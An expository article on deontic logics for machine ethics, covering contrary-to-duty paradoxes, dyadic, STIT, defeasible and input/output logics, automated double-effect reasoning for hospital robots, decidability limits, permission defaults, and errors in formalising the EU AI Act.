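Two shorter paradoxes come from the rule that whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. In 1941 Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, pointed out that if someone ought to mail a letter, it follows that they ought to mail it or burn it, since Om implies O(m ∨ b). Burning the letter would fulfil this derived duty. A robot that must fulfil all its duties would still mail the letter, because burning it breaches Om, but a program that picks one derived duty and acts on that alone might burn it. Hansen argues in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that restricting the rule does not solve Ross's paradox.

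James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murder (1984) does more damage. Let k stand for "Smith kills" and g for "Smith kills gently":

1. O¬k, k → Og, and k (he ought not to kill, if he kills he ought to do it gently, and he kills)
2. Og (from 1, by modus ponens)
3. Ok (from 2, because killing gently is killing)

Smith therefore ought to kill, which contradicts O¬k by A3.

### Duties that depend on circumstances

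Dyadic deontic logic has a separate operator for conditional duties, O(q | p), which means that q ought to be the case given p. Logicians usually explain it by ranking possible worlds from better to worse. O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds, and q is an unconditional duty if it holds in all the best worlds overall.

In the surgery case, someone might rank the possibilities like this:

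| Rank | Does Jones operate? | Does he tell the patient he will? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No |
| Third | No | No |
| Worst | No | Yes |

Jones ought to operate, because he does so in the best case. Given that he operates, he ought to tell the patient, and given that he doesn't, he ought to keep quiet. The duties to tell and to keep quiet don't contradict each other, because they have different conditions. Someone who thinks operating without telling the patient is worse than not operating can swap the two middle rows and get the same three duties. Forrester's paradox also disappears, because Smith's duty to kill gently given that he kills doesn't imply an unconditional duty to kill.

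The drawback is that a fact no longer triggers a duty. One cannot derive O¬t from ¬s and O(¬t | ¬s). Telling the patient is still part of the best case, so Ot remains true even while Jones is driving home. A robot that carries messages for Jones and acts on Ot would tell the patient to expect an operation that never happens, which is the worst outcome in the table.

Advocates of dyadic logic usually answer that a fact triggers a duty only once it is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. When it is too late to operate, only the bottom two rows remain, and silence is the better of them. But people tell patients about an operation beforehand, when the surgeon can still change his mind, so the duty would be triggered too late to guide the messenger. Letting every true statement trigger duties would be worse, because a man who is going to kill his mother, but could still decide not to, would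 already have a duty to kill her gently.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones, two logicians, tried to deal with this by distinguishing ideal duties from actual ones, and they revised their system several times between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found that the latest version still gives absurd results. Suppose that a student can get an A, B, C or D in an exam:

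1. Given an A or a B, the grade ought to be an A. Given a C or a D, it ought to be a C.
2. In either case, the grade ought to be "A or C", because only the part of a duty that is possible in the circumstances matters.
3. Given any of the four grades, it therefore ought to be "A or C", because a duty that holds in two sets of circumstances also holds in their union.
4. Given a B, C or D, it still ought to be "A or C", because a duty survives in narrower circumstances as long as it can still be fulfilled.
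5. Given a B, C or D, it ought to be a C.

So a student who misses an A ought to get a C, even if a B is possible. A ranking-based logic blocks line 4 because, without the A, the best remaining grade is a B, which does not satisfy "A or C".

Kjos-Hanssen also proved that the strongest version of the 1997 system has only three kinds of model. Two are trivial, and in the third the only duty is to avoid a single forbidden world. A hospital could use that system to forbid one exact course of events and nothing else. Carmo and Jones had worked on these axioms for 25 years, so careful thought by experts is not enough to show that a deontic logic is safe. Kjos-Hanssen found the exam argument by studying the output of a computer algebra script, and checked the results in the proof assistant Lean.

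### What an agent ought to do

Jones could still reverse his choice not to operate, but for the messenger robot that choice is a fact about a colleague. SDL and basic dyadic logic can't express this difference because they don't assign duties to particular agents. Logics of agency add an operator for "a sees to it that p", usually shortened to STIT.

This makes it possible to distinguish a duty to refrain from a duty to prevent. A robot that ought not to light a candle only has to refrain, but one that ought to see to it that the candle stays unlit may have to lock the candle away from everyone else. The 2006 sketch of Asimov's first law uses the second, more demanding kind of duty.

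John Horty, a philosopher, also separated what an agent ought to do from what ought to be the case. Suppose a gambler has five dollars and can bet them, either winning five more or losing everything. In the best possible world he bets and wins, so under SDL's semantics it ought to be that he gambles. But nobody would conclude that he ought to gamble, since he might lose, and that conclusion does not follow in Horty's logic. The messenger robot is in a similar position. Telling the patient is best if Jones operates and worst if he doesn't, so the robot needs information about Jones before it can have a duty to tell the patient or a duty not to.

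Bringsjord and colleagues chose a version of Horty's logic for their hospital robots because it applies to agents and actions. But it doesn't solve Chisholm's paradox by itself. Horty's operator follows the same basic laws as SDL's O, so writing the paradox's four sentences with ordinary if-then still produces a contradiction. The logic also needs care with shared duties. If a nurse ought to see to it that a patient gets a meal and a colleague brings it first, the nurse hasn't seen to it, but nobody has done anything wrong.

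Many real duties also involve time. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine a separate "ought" for each agent with operators for "at the next moment" and "until". A borrower's duty to pay interest until the loan is repaid can then be a single formula. So can a power to create duties. If b has offered to sell a phone to a, then a has the power

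◇[a]X(O<sub>a</sub>[a]p ∧ O<sub>b</sub>[b]q).

Here ◇ means "it is possible that", [a] means "a sees to it that", and X means "at the next moment". The formula p means that a pays, and q means that b hands over the phone. So by accepting the offer, a can put both a and b under an obligation that neither has now.

Rong and Ding prove that their logic is decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any given formula is a theorem. They did not build such a program, and for a closely related logic the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. They also assume that each agent always has at least one permitted action, so an agent never faces a conflict in which every available action is wrong.

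### When duties conflict

Duties can conflict even if nobody has broken a rule. Suppose a woman has promised one friend to attend a meeting and another to stay away. Some logics tolerate such a conflict by giving up one of the principles behind deontic explosion, such as the one that combines two duties into one. But they also lose harmless conclusions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same woman also ought to visit someone and, if she visits, to hand over a letter. None of these logics can prove that she ought to hand over the letter, although it has nothing to do with her conflicting promises.

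Defeasible deontic logic handles conflicts by letting some rules override others. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a dog called Fido. You ought not to kill Fido if he is a dog, but you ought to if he is a dog and is attacking a child. Under SDL's if-then, both rules would apply during an attack and produce a contradiction. In a defeasible logic, the prohibition holds only if no stronger rule defeats it.

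To see how this works, imagine a care robot whose patient tells it in confidence about an illness and then makes a serious threat to kill his brother. Let c stand for "the patient spoke in confidence" and h for "the patient made a serious threat". Let w stand for "the robot warns the brother" and i for "the robot tells the brother about the illness". The arrow ⇒ marks a rule that can have exceptions:

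- r1: c ⇒ O¬w
- r2: c ⇒ O¬i
- r3: h ⇒ Ow
- Priority: r3 > r1

Both c and h are true, so all three rules apply. No rule conflicts with r2, so the robot ought not to mention the illness. Rules r1 and r3 have opposite conclusions, and r3 has priority, so the robot ought to warn the brother. If the hospital reversed the priority, the robot would have to stay silent about the threat. If the hospital set no priority, a cautious version of the logic would derive neither duty, and the robot would have to ask a human.

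New facts can also remove a conclusion. If the robot learns that the patient was rehearsing a play, h is no longer true, so r3 no longer applies and the robot again has a duty not to warn the brother. In SDL, adding facts never removes a conclusion, so it can't handle exceptions.

The designer has to supply the priority of r3 over r1, which the logic then applies. Sometimes a designer can use a general principle, such as that the more specific rule wins. That would settle Fido's case, because every attacking dog is a dog. It wouldn't help the robot, because people can speak in confidence without making threats and make threats without speaking in confidence. The designer could make r3 more specific by changing its condition to "c and h", but would first have to decide that a threat should override confidentiality. Some people would decide otherwise, arguing that patients who expect the robot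 to report their threats will stop mentioning them, and then nobody can warn the people threatened.

Default rules can also deal with Chisholm's paradox. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* uses a version about a manager who ought to review a budget and, if she does, to submit it for approval. The logic accepts a duty as a conclusion only if the duty is consistent with the facts. If she doesn't review the budget, the logic drops the duty to review it and therefore the duty to submit it, which removes the contradiction. But an auditor also wants to know which duty the manager broke, so a program that drops the duty must record the breach some other way.

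### Rules as inputs and outputs

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents a rule as a pair (a, b), meaning "if a, then b ought to be", rather than as a statement that can be true or false. The input is a set of facts, and the output is a set of obligations, which are the conclusions of the rules whose conditions follow from those facts.

For the surgery case, the rules are (⊤, s), (s, t) and (¬s, ¬t), where ⊤ is always true, so the first rule always applies. If the input is ¬s, the simplest version of the logic outputs s and ¬t, meaning that Jones ought to operate and ought not to tell the patient that he will. The rule (s, t) doesn't apply, because s is only a duty and not a fact, so there is no contradiction. A version that fed duties back in as inputs would also derive t, which contradicts ¬t.

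With the simple version, a program that treated the output as a list of instructions would have Jones operate without telling the patient, although he should tell the patient if he operates. The output s should be read as the duty he is breaking, and ¬t as what he should do given that breach. Someone has to write this distinction into the robot's control program.

Input/output logic has the advantage that facts trigger duties directly, as they do in law. It also works for people who deny that commands can be true or false. But because obligations appear only as outputs, it is unclear how to put them inside larger statements, such as "the nurse believes that the robot ought to call". For the same reason, the logic is hard to combine with logics of knowledge and agency.

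### Testing several logics on one case

Each logic has a different weakness, so it makes sense to try several before building a robot around one. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents a method for this called LogiKEy. It translates each deontic logic into classical higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties ("every property of this patient") as well as individuals. Powerful theorem provers already exist for higher-order logic, so nobody has to write a new one for each deontic logic.

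The translation states what each operator means, so a deontic formula becomes a property that a possible world may or may not have. For example, O(q | p) becomes "every world that has p, and is at least as good as every other world that has p, also has q." Translating system E, a dyadic logic, this way took about 30 lines of Isabelle code.

The work has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the application. If a test fails in one layer, the designer can change a lower one, even the logic. The designer must also prove on paper that each translation is faithful, meaning that it makes exactly the right formulas valid.

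Benzmüller and colleagues tried this on European data protection law, which requires a company to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data it has processed unlawfully. They added a duty, taken from elsewhere, to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that the company has processed the data of a man called Peter unlawfully. In SDL, a prover found a contradiction within milliseconds. It also proved that the company ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought to keep them, and that someone ought to kill a woman called Mary. In system E, the model finder Nitpick, which searches for situations that make a set of formulas true, showed that the axioms were consistent, and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

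This shows clearly what is wrong with SDL, but a company would also need the right answer about Peter's data. If it asks system E what it ought to do, without a condition, the axioms imply that it ought to keep the data, because in the best worlds it processed them lawfully and has no reason to erase them. To get the duty to erase the data, the company has to ask what it ought to do given that it processed them unlawfully.

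David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the same approach for a much more ambitious theory, Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. Gewirth, a philosopher, argued that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally committed to claiming a right to freedom and well-being, and to granting it to every other agent. In outline, the formal proof goes as follows:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. That purpose is good, at least to me.
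3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. Other people therefore ought not to interfere with them, which is what it means for me to have a right to them.
6. "I" could be any agent, so every agent has this right.

The proof needs an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic, combined with a logic for words like "I" whose meaning depends on the speaker. Isabelle verified each step, and its provers helped find and fix minor problems in Gewirth's argument.

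The verification doesn't settle the main dispute about the argument. A sceptic can agree that she needs her freedom but deny that this puts anyone else under a duty. The formal proof relies on added assumptions about goodness, obligation and interference to get from line 4 to line 5, and the sceptic can reject them. But she now has to say which one she rejects, so the formalisation makes the disagreement more precise.

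More expressive logics have been harder to test. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) applies LogiKEy to passages from the Act. SDL was adequate for part of the Act's list of prohibited practices. Carmo and Jones's logic also handled duties that arise after a breach, such as a provider's duty to correct or withdraw a non-compliant high-risk system. But Nitpick could not find any model for a logic with both time and agency, probably because the logic has only infinite models and Nitpick searches only finite ones. Lawniczak then tried two ways of adding agents to Carmo and Jones's logic. Nitpick found models of one version with at most two possible worlds, and models of the other with only one world, which leaves an agent nothing to choose between.

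### How to choose

A designer should start with the simplest logic that can express the code, and make it more complicated only if it fails a test that matters for the machine. If other people can never break a rule in a way that affects the machine, SDL may be enough. Otherwise, these cases make a reasonable minimum:

1. *The surgery case.* A model finder should find a situation in which all four sentences are true, and no sentence should follow from the other three. Then the designer should ask for the duty to keep quiet, in the exact form in which the robot will ask for it.
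2. *An absurd duty.* The designer asks whether someone ought to kill Mary, or anything else unrelated to the axioms. If the answer is yes, the logic has exploded or the axioms contradict each other. Running the same axioms in another logic helps to tell which.
3. *The gentle murder.* The logic should not derive a duty to kill from a duty to kill gently.
4. *The exam grades.* When the best option is gone, the second-best should not become forbidden.
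5. *A conflict of duties.* The designer runs it with a priority, with the priority reversed, and with none. The first two runs should give opposite verdicts, and unrelated duties should survive all three.
6. *The gambler and the candle.* These matter if the robot's duties depend on what other people do. The logic should not recommend a bet just because the best outcome involves winning it, and it should distinguish refraining from preventing.
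7. *A case of realistic size.* A logic may pass every other test on paper and still be useless if the prover runs out of time on one ward's rules.

A wrong choice of logic is easiest to notice when it produces a contradiction or an absurd duty. A missing duty is harder to spot, because the axioms may be consistent and every proof valid. In the data protection case, a designer who checked only that nobody had to kill Mary would have approved system E without noticing that the program still required the company to keep Peter's data.

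## Proving that an action is permitted

Once a designer has an ethical code and a logic that can express it, a theorem prover can derive verdicts from them. The 2006 proposal for hospital robots includes a worked example short enough to follow in full.

### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues imagine two robots that look after an intensive care unit overnight in 2020. R1 cares for a patient who is on life support but should slowly recover. R2 cares for a patient whose extreme pain takes a very costly drug to control. Each robot could do something terrible. R1 could end the life support ("term" in the formulas) so that the patient's organs can go to five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay the pain drug ("delay") to save the hospital money.

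The hospital has four candidate codes. In simplified notation, Ought(R1, term) means that R1 ought to see to it that life support ends, and Does(R1, term) means that R1 does so.

| Code | What it requires |
|---|---|
| J | Ought(R1, term) |
| J⋆ | Everything in J, and Ought(R2, delay) |
| O | Ought(R2, ¬delay) |
| O⋆ | Everything in O, and Ought(R1, ¬term) |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and O is closer to common sense. The example then ranks the four possible outcomes. It uses signs instead of numbers, so that the ranking doesn't presuppose utilitarianism:

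| Life support | Pain drug | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps it on | R2 gives it | +!! |
| R1 keeps it on | R2 delays it | − |
| R1 ends it | R2 gives it | −! |
| R1 ends it | R2 delays it | −!! |

Each row is an axiom. The first, for instance, is (Does(R1, ¬term) ∧ Does(R2, ¬delay)) → (+!!). The program supposes each code in turn and asks whether the best outcome follows. The answer is no for J, J⋆ and O, and yes for O⋆:

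1. O⋆ (the supposition)
2. Ought(R1, ¬term) (from 1)
3. Ought(R2, ¬delay) (from 1, because O⋆ includes O)
4. Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, ¬delay) (from 2 and 3, if the robots do what they ought)
5. +!! (from 4 and the ranking)

Under J⋆, the same steps lead to the worst outcome. Code O fails because it doesn't mention R1, which may or may not end the life support. Under O, the best outcome could happen only by luck.

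### What people decided before the proof began

In this example, people made the moral judgments when they ranked the outcomes. If someone swapped the labels +!! and −!!, the same program would recommend J⋆. The program shows that O⋆ is the only candidate that guarantees the top row. This is easy to see with two robots and two actions, but it would be much less obvious with forty of each.

The formulas leave out the reasons for the two terrible actions. The cost of the drug and the five people waiting for organs appear only in the story, so the formulas would stay the same if the drug cost ten times as much or if fifty people were waiting. A hospital may want this, since a rule against killing patients for their organs is supposed to hold however many people would benefit. But the program can't help anyone who wonders whether the ranking is right, because the formulas contain no reasons against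 it.

Line 4 of the proof is a bigger problem. The codes state what the robots ought to do, while the ranking is about what they actually do. Bringsjord and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations:

Ought(R, Ought(R, p)) → Does(R, p).

An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has that obligation. The codes as written contain only single oughts, so they don't meet this condition. Bringsjord and colleagues say that the proofs are easy if the obligations are stringent, and they leave it to human overseers with reasoning software to show that the obligations are stringent.

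In John Horty's logic, which the paper uses, a single ought always implies a double one. If R2 ought to give the drug, then R2 ought to see to it that it ought to give the drug. This follows because what a robot ought to do at a given moment doesn't depend on what anyone chooses at that moment. R2's obligation therefore holds whichever choice R2 makes, so its best choices guarantee that obligation, and in this logic a robot ought to see to whatever its best choices guarantee.

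This makes every obligation stringent, so the assumption amounts to Ought(R, p) → Does(R, p). That is the agent's version of Op → p, which standard deontic logic leaves out because people don't always do their duty. The hospital wanted to know whether its robots would do their duty, but the proof assumes they will. The formula is still sensible as an instruction to the engineers who build the robots.

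The four queries also compare whole codes. They don't test whether R2 may give this patient this dose now, which a robot must establish if it may act only when it can prove that the action is permitted.

### Double effect in a theorem prover

The doctrine of double effect judges a single action that has both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, chose it partly because experiments had found that people's choices in a series of moral dilemmas follow it, whatever their ethical views. In their version, an action complies with the doctrine if it meets five conditions:

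1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends only good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have been in a situation that required the action.

They state the first four in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. One part, the event calculus, describes how actions change facts over time. The rest is operators for mental states and duties. For example, B(a, t, p) means that agent a believes p at time t, and I(a, t, p) means that a intends it. The logic also has a conditional "ought", which avoids the standard paradoxes. They leave out the fifth condition because a program would have to reason about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute.

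The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". To test whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in the first effect and checks whether the second still follows. For example, if a thrown stone breaks a window, the window would have stayed whole without the stone, so throwing the stone was a means of breaking it.

Their main test is a trolley that will kill two people, P1 and P2, unless the agent throws a switch. The switch sends the trolley to a second track, where it will kill P3. The conditions apply as follows:

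1. Nothing in the axioms forbids throwing the switch.
2. Each death counts as −1, and the benefit must exceed 0.5. Two people die if the agent does nothing and one dies if it throws the switch, so the gain is 1.
3. The axioms state that the agent ought to save P1 and P2. A rule of the logic turns a duty that the agent believes it has into an intention, so the agent intends that they live. No intention to kill P3 follows.
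4. If the program deletes everything about P3, the trolley still leaves the first track, and P1 and P2 still live. P3's death is therefore only a side effect.

The agent may throw the switch. In a second version there is no switch, and the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing P3 in front of it. Without P3, nothing stops the trolley, so P3's death is a means of stopping it, and the fourth condition rules out the push.

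The switch case took 39 formulas. Simulating it took 0.59 seconds without the action and 1.12 seconds with it. The theorem prover, ShadowProver, took another 0.57 seconds to verify the first and third conditions in both versions together. The fourth condition took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. These times are fast enough for a demonstration, but the 2006 proposal allowed for four million formulas in a hospital, about 100,000 times as many. As in the hospital example, people also supplied the moral starting points, which were the value of a life and the duty to save P1 and P2.

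The definition of "means" has a flaw that would matter in a hospital. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object, but they maintain that it still works. Suppose a robot vaccinates a patient. The patient's arm is sore that evening, and two weeks later the patient is immune. The soreness doesn't cause the immunity. But both effects involve the patient, so the program deletes every formula about the patient and then can't prove that the patient becomes immune. It therefore classifies the soreness as a means and rules out the vaccination. Most medical side effects happen to the patient being treated, so the program would rule out most treatments for the same reason.

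The third condition also requires access to the machine's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with the doctrine. Nobody could tell the cars apart by watching this one manoeuvre. An inspector could ask each car what it intends, but the verdict would depend on the car answering honestly. The 2017 version also can't handle uncertainty, such as a switch that works nine times out of ten.

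### What provers have done since

The same group's later cases were still small. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, describe a program that can lock guns. In one simulation, it locks the gun of a man who is about to shoot innocent people. In the other, it lets the police shoot him because the doctrine of double effect permits killing one attacker to save four officers. On an ordinary laptop, ShadowProver took less than a second to produce the result for the locked gun and three seconds for the police shooting.

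The proofs depend on an axiom that forbids preventing another person from achieving their goals, unless double effect overrides it. Read literally, the axiom also forbids taking the last seat on a train when another passenger is hurrying towards it. It gives the right answer about the shooter, but would need a lot of work before anyone used it more widely.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider a more realistic case, in which a program receives reports from several other machines and the reports may contradict one another. The program has to weigh the arguments behind the reports, rather than derive every statement from the contradiction, and recommend an action to people, with reasons.

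Other researchers have moved from trolley problems to legislation, translating data protection rules and passages of the European AI Act for Isabelle. Provers for the logic behind the hospital example have also improved. According to Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, the original implementation could verify proofs, but it had no search that was guaranteed to stop and couldn't explain why a search had failed.

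Their own algorithm always stops and returns either a proof or a counter-model. It starts from the formula and applies the rules of inference backwards, breaking the formula into its parts. Since a formula has only finitely many parts, the search must either finish or repeat itself, and the algorithm checks for repetition. If it finds no proof, it builds a counter-model from the failed search. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021), Lyon's doctoral thesis, had already used a single search to find proofs and build counter-models.

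Lyon and van Berkel use the algorithm to determine which duties an agent has, whether a planned choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. In the hospital, a query about code O would return a situation in which R2 gives the drug and R1 ends the life support. An overseer could see from this that the code needs a rule for R1. But Lyon and van Berkel warn that such methods may not suit decisions a machine must make quickly.

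### When a search never ends

The guarantee depends on a logic without quantifiers, so a designer can't write "every patient in severe pain gets a drug" as a single formula. First-order logic has "every" and "some", but it is only semi-decidable. A program that goes through all possible proofs in order will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the axioms, but it may search forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid.

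Suppose a robot has searched for ten minutes without finding a proof that it may give a drug. It can't tell whether no proof exists or the search needs more time. Searching for a counter-model at the same time helps, because that search will succeed if a finite counter-model exists. But some formulas have only infinite counter-models, and then neither search ends.

Rice's theorem is a related limit on what people can find out about a robot's program. As *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) states it, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. A semantic property concerns what a program does, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Behaving ethically is presumably such a property, however it is defined.

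Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reach a similar conclusion from Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot guard has to release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input could make it send a trolley towards workers on the track. The guard can read all the code, and nothing happens by chance. Even so, no program for the guard gets every case right:

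1. Suppose the guard could always tell whether some input makes the software send a trolley towards the workers.
2. Take any program B whose input is fixed. We want to know whether B ever stops.
3. Write switch software that, on receiving an input of length n, runs B for n steps. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it chooses the safe track.
4. Some input makes this software dangerous exactly when B eventually stops.
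5. The guard's verdict on the software would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved that no program can do.

The switch software itself always finishes quickly, so requiring fast software wouldn't help the guard.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a hospital only needs to know about the program it will use, and its engineers can write that program so that a proof is possible. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* goes too far in concluding that guarantees from program verification "can never be total". A proof can cover everything one program might do, as long as its assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings hold.

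Englert and colleagues admit that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. This arrangement is good because checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one. An honest engineer could bring the proof with her, and the guard would only have to check it.

### Moral computations that take too long

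A program that is sure to finish may still take years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates an intractable problem with a salad bar, where the best salad depends on how the ingredients combine. Choosing a robot's tasks for the night is a similar problem if the value of one task depends on the others. With 30 possible tasks there are about a billion combinations, and a program that tries a million per second would need 18 minutes to try them all. With 50 tasks it would need about 36 years.

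Logics for duties differ widely in difficulty:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Deriving duties and permissions in one very restricted defeasible logic | Tractable |
| Finding a situation that satisfies a set of formulas without quantifiers or deontic operators | NP-complete: nobody knows a tractable method, and most experts believe there is none |
| Testing validity in several basic logics of necessity | PSPACE-complete: probably harder still |
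| Deciding formulas in the standard logic of several agents' choices | NEXPTIME-complete: certainly intractable |
| Testing validity in first-order logic | Undecidable: no program can do it for every formula |

Choosing the rules can be as hard as applying them. A designer might want a code that nobody gains by breaking while everyone else keeps it, and that also gives the highest total utility. Finding such a code is intractable in general, even if the designer knows exactly what everyone wants. This is less of a problem than a robot that applies its rules slowly, because a hospital can spend a year choosing its code.

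Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right if a perfect machine has to find the best answer to every possible problem, but people can't do that either. The results in the table describe worst cases. Engineers regularly use theorem provers and logics that are intractable or undecidable in general, because the formulas they meet in practice are often much easier. Stenseke makes this point about checking software, and suggests using complexity results to choose a suitable logic.

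### Keeping the search short

One way to do this is to restrict the language. The tractable logic in the table allows only simple statements and their negations, with operators for duty and permission attached to them. A rule about every patient then becomes a separate rule for each patient, and the designer can't put one duty inside another.

A hospital can also make the question decidable by fixing the list of people and things that its formulas are about. On a ward with 12 patients, "every patient" means these 12, so the designer can replace the quantifier with 12 statements, one for each patient. The number of statements can grow quickly, though. A rule that compares any three patients needs 1,728 statements on this ward and eight million in a hospital with 200 patients. Someone also has to update the list whenever a patient arrives.

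Restricting the language doesn't help much if a robot has two seconds to act and the proof takes three. The designer therefore has to set a time limit for the proof and decide what the robot should do if the proof isn't finished by then.

### What "not proved permitted" should mean

A failed search for a proof that an action is permitted should mean only that the program has not found one. Suppose a designer tells the program to add "forbidden" to its axioms whenever such a search fails. R2 might fail to prove that it may give the drug, and also fail to prove that it may withhold it. The program would then label both actions forbidden, which implies that R2 ought both to withhold the drug and to give it. These duties contradict each other in standard deontic logic, and from the contradiction the program could prove that any action is permitted. The program should instead record a failed search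 as unresolved and leave its axioms unchanged.

The robot still has to do something. The 2006 proposal has it stop and wait for the human overseers. This suits R1, because the life support keeps running. But if R2 does nothing, the patient doesn't get the drug, which is the delay O⋆ forbids. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each kind of decision, and should use the prover to establish in advance, when there is plenty of time, that the fallback is permitted. R2's fallback could be to give a dose that a doctor has already approved and call a nurse.

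For actions other than the fallback, the designer can forbid whatever the program hasn't proved permitted, or allow whatever it hasn't proved forbidden. Logicians make a related distinction between strong permission, which requires an explicit permission, and weak permission, which requires only the absence of a prohibition. The defaults fail in different ways:

| | Forbid unless proved permitted | Allow unless proved forbidden |
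|---|---|---|
| The designer forgot a prohibition | The robot usually holds back | The robot may do harm |
| The designer forgot a fact needed for permission | The robot withholds help | The robot helps |
| Time runs out | The robot withholds help or avoids harm | The robot helps or does harm |

A system can permit actions by default even if its description doesn't say so. In the double effect program, an action passes the first condition if the axioms don't prove that it is forbidden, and passes part of the third if they don't prove a bad intention. Accidentally leaving out a prohibition therefore makes it easier to prove that an action complies with the doctrine. Olson's FULL has a similar weakness, although its stated default is to forbid.

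Once the program that guards guns has proved that a shot is forbidden, it uses the first default and keeps the gun locked unless it can also prove that double effect overrides the prohibition. This is desirable for the attacker's gun. But the proof that the police may fire took three seconds, and if their guns stayed locked during that time, the four officers would have no working weapon against an armed man.

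Forbidding any action that hasn't been proved permitted is the better default for actions that are rare and impossible to undo, such as ending life support. Allowing unproved actions is better for the thousands of small things a robot does every hour, because a robot that needed a proof before every turn of its wheels would take too long to reach a patient. A hospital can use both defaults if someone sorts the actions first. The sorting won't be perfect, since parking a trolley in a corridor is usually harmless but is dangerous if it blocks a fire exit.

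Referring cases to a person can correct some of these mistakes, but the person needs to know why the search failed. If the program found a counter-model, it can show a nurse, for example, that the axioms leave open whether the patient has already had a dose tonight. The nurse can then check the chart and add the missing fact. If the program ran out of time, the nurse has to decide without its help.

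## Translating rules and facts into formulas

Before a theorem prover can judge a robot's action, someone has to translate the rule, the general facts of the domain and the robot's present situation into formulas. Suppose a hospital forbids giving any patient a second dose of a painkiller within four hours, and a nurse gave Anna an injection of it an hour ago:

- Rule: ∀x (RecentDose(x) → F give(x))
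- General fact: ∀x (RecentInjection(x) → RecentDose(x))
- Situation: RecentInjection(anna)

The prover derives F give(anna), so the robot must not give Anna the drug. If the translator thought only of tablets and left out the general fact, the prohibition would no longer follow. A robot allowed to do whatever the prover hasn't shown to be forbidden would give her a second dose. If the nurse entered the injection under another patient's name, the prover would derive that the robot must withhold the drug from the wrong person. In both cases the prover would reason correctly from its formulas, but the result would not be a reliable guide to what the robot may do.

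### A proof about the wrong law

This can happen to specialists. Lawniczak translated part of the European AI Act's list of prohibited practices for Isabelle and printed the legal text alongside the code. The two differ in at least four places:

| The Act | The formulas |
|---|---|
| Bans harmful social scoring, whoever does it | Ban it only if public authorities use the system |
| Covers systems that distort people's behaviour as their objective or as their effect | Cover only systems with that purpose |
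| Requires "significant harm" | Require physical or psychological harm |
| Protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability, or their social or economic situation | Protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability |

All four differences match the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act, so Lawniczak probably wrote the formulas from that draft. With these formulas, the program would find no ban on a private insurer scoring its customers' social behaviour and treating them badly for it, or on an app that manipulates people in debt into ruinous loans.

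The software tests didn't reveal these errors. An automatic prover derived the ban for an example system that met all the conditions, and the model finder Nitpick produced a counter-model when Lawniczak removed some of them. Both results were correct, but the example used the same vocabulary as the formulas, so it couldn't show that the vocabulary was wrong. Someone has to compare the code with the Act to find the errors.

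Fitting a law to a familiar logical pattern can also change what the law requires. If a provider has reason to think that its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. Lawniczak arranged this duty like Chisholm's surgery case, which needs a sentence about what to do when nobody has broken the first duty. The added sentence forbids corrective action on a system that complies, so a company that improved a compliant system would break a rule that isn't in the Act. Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not".

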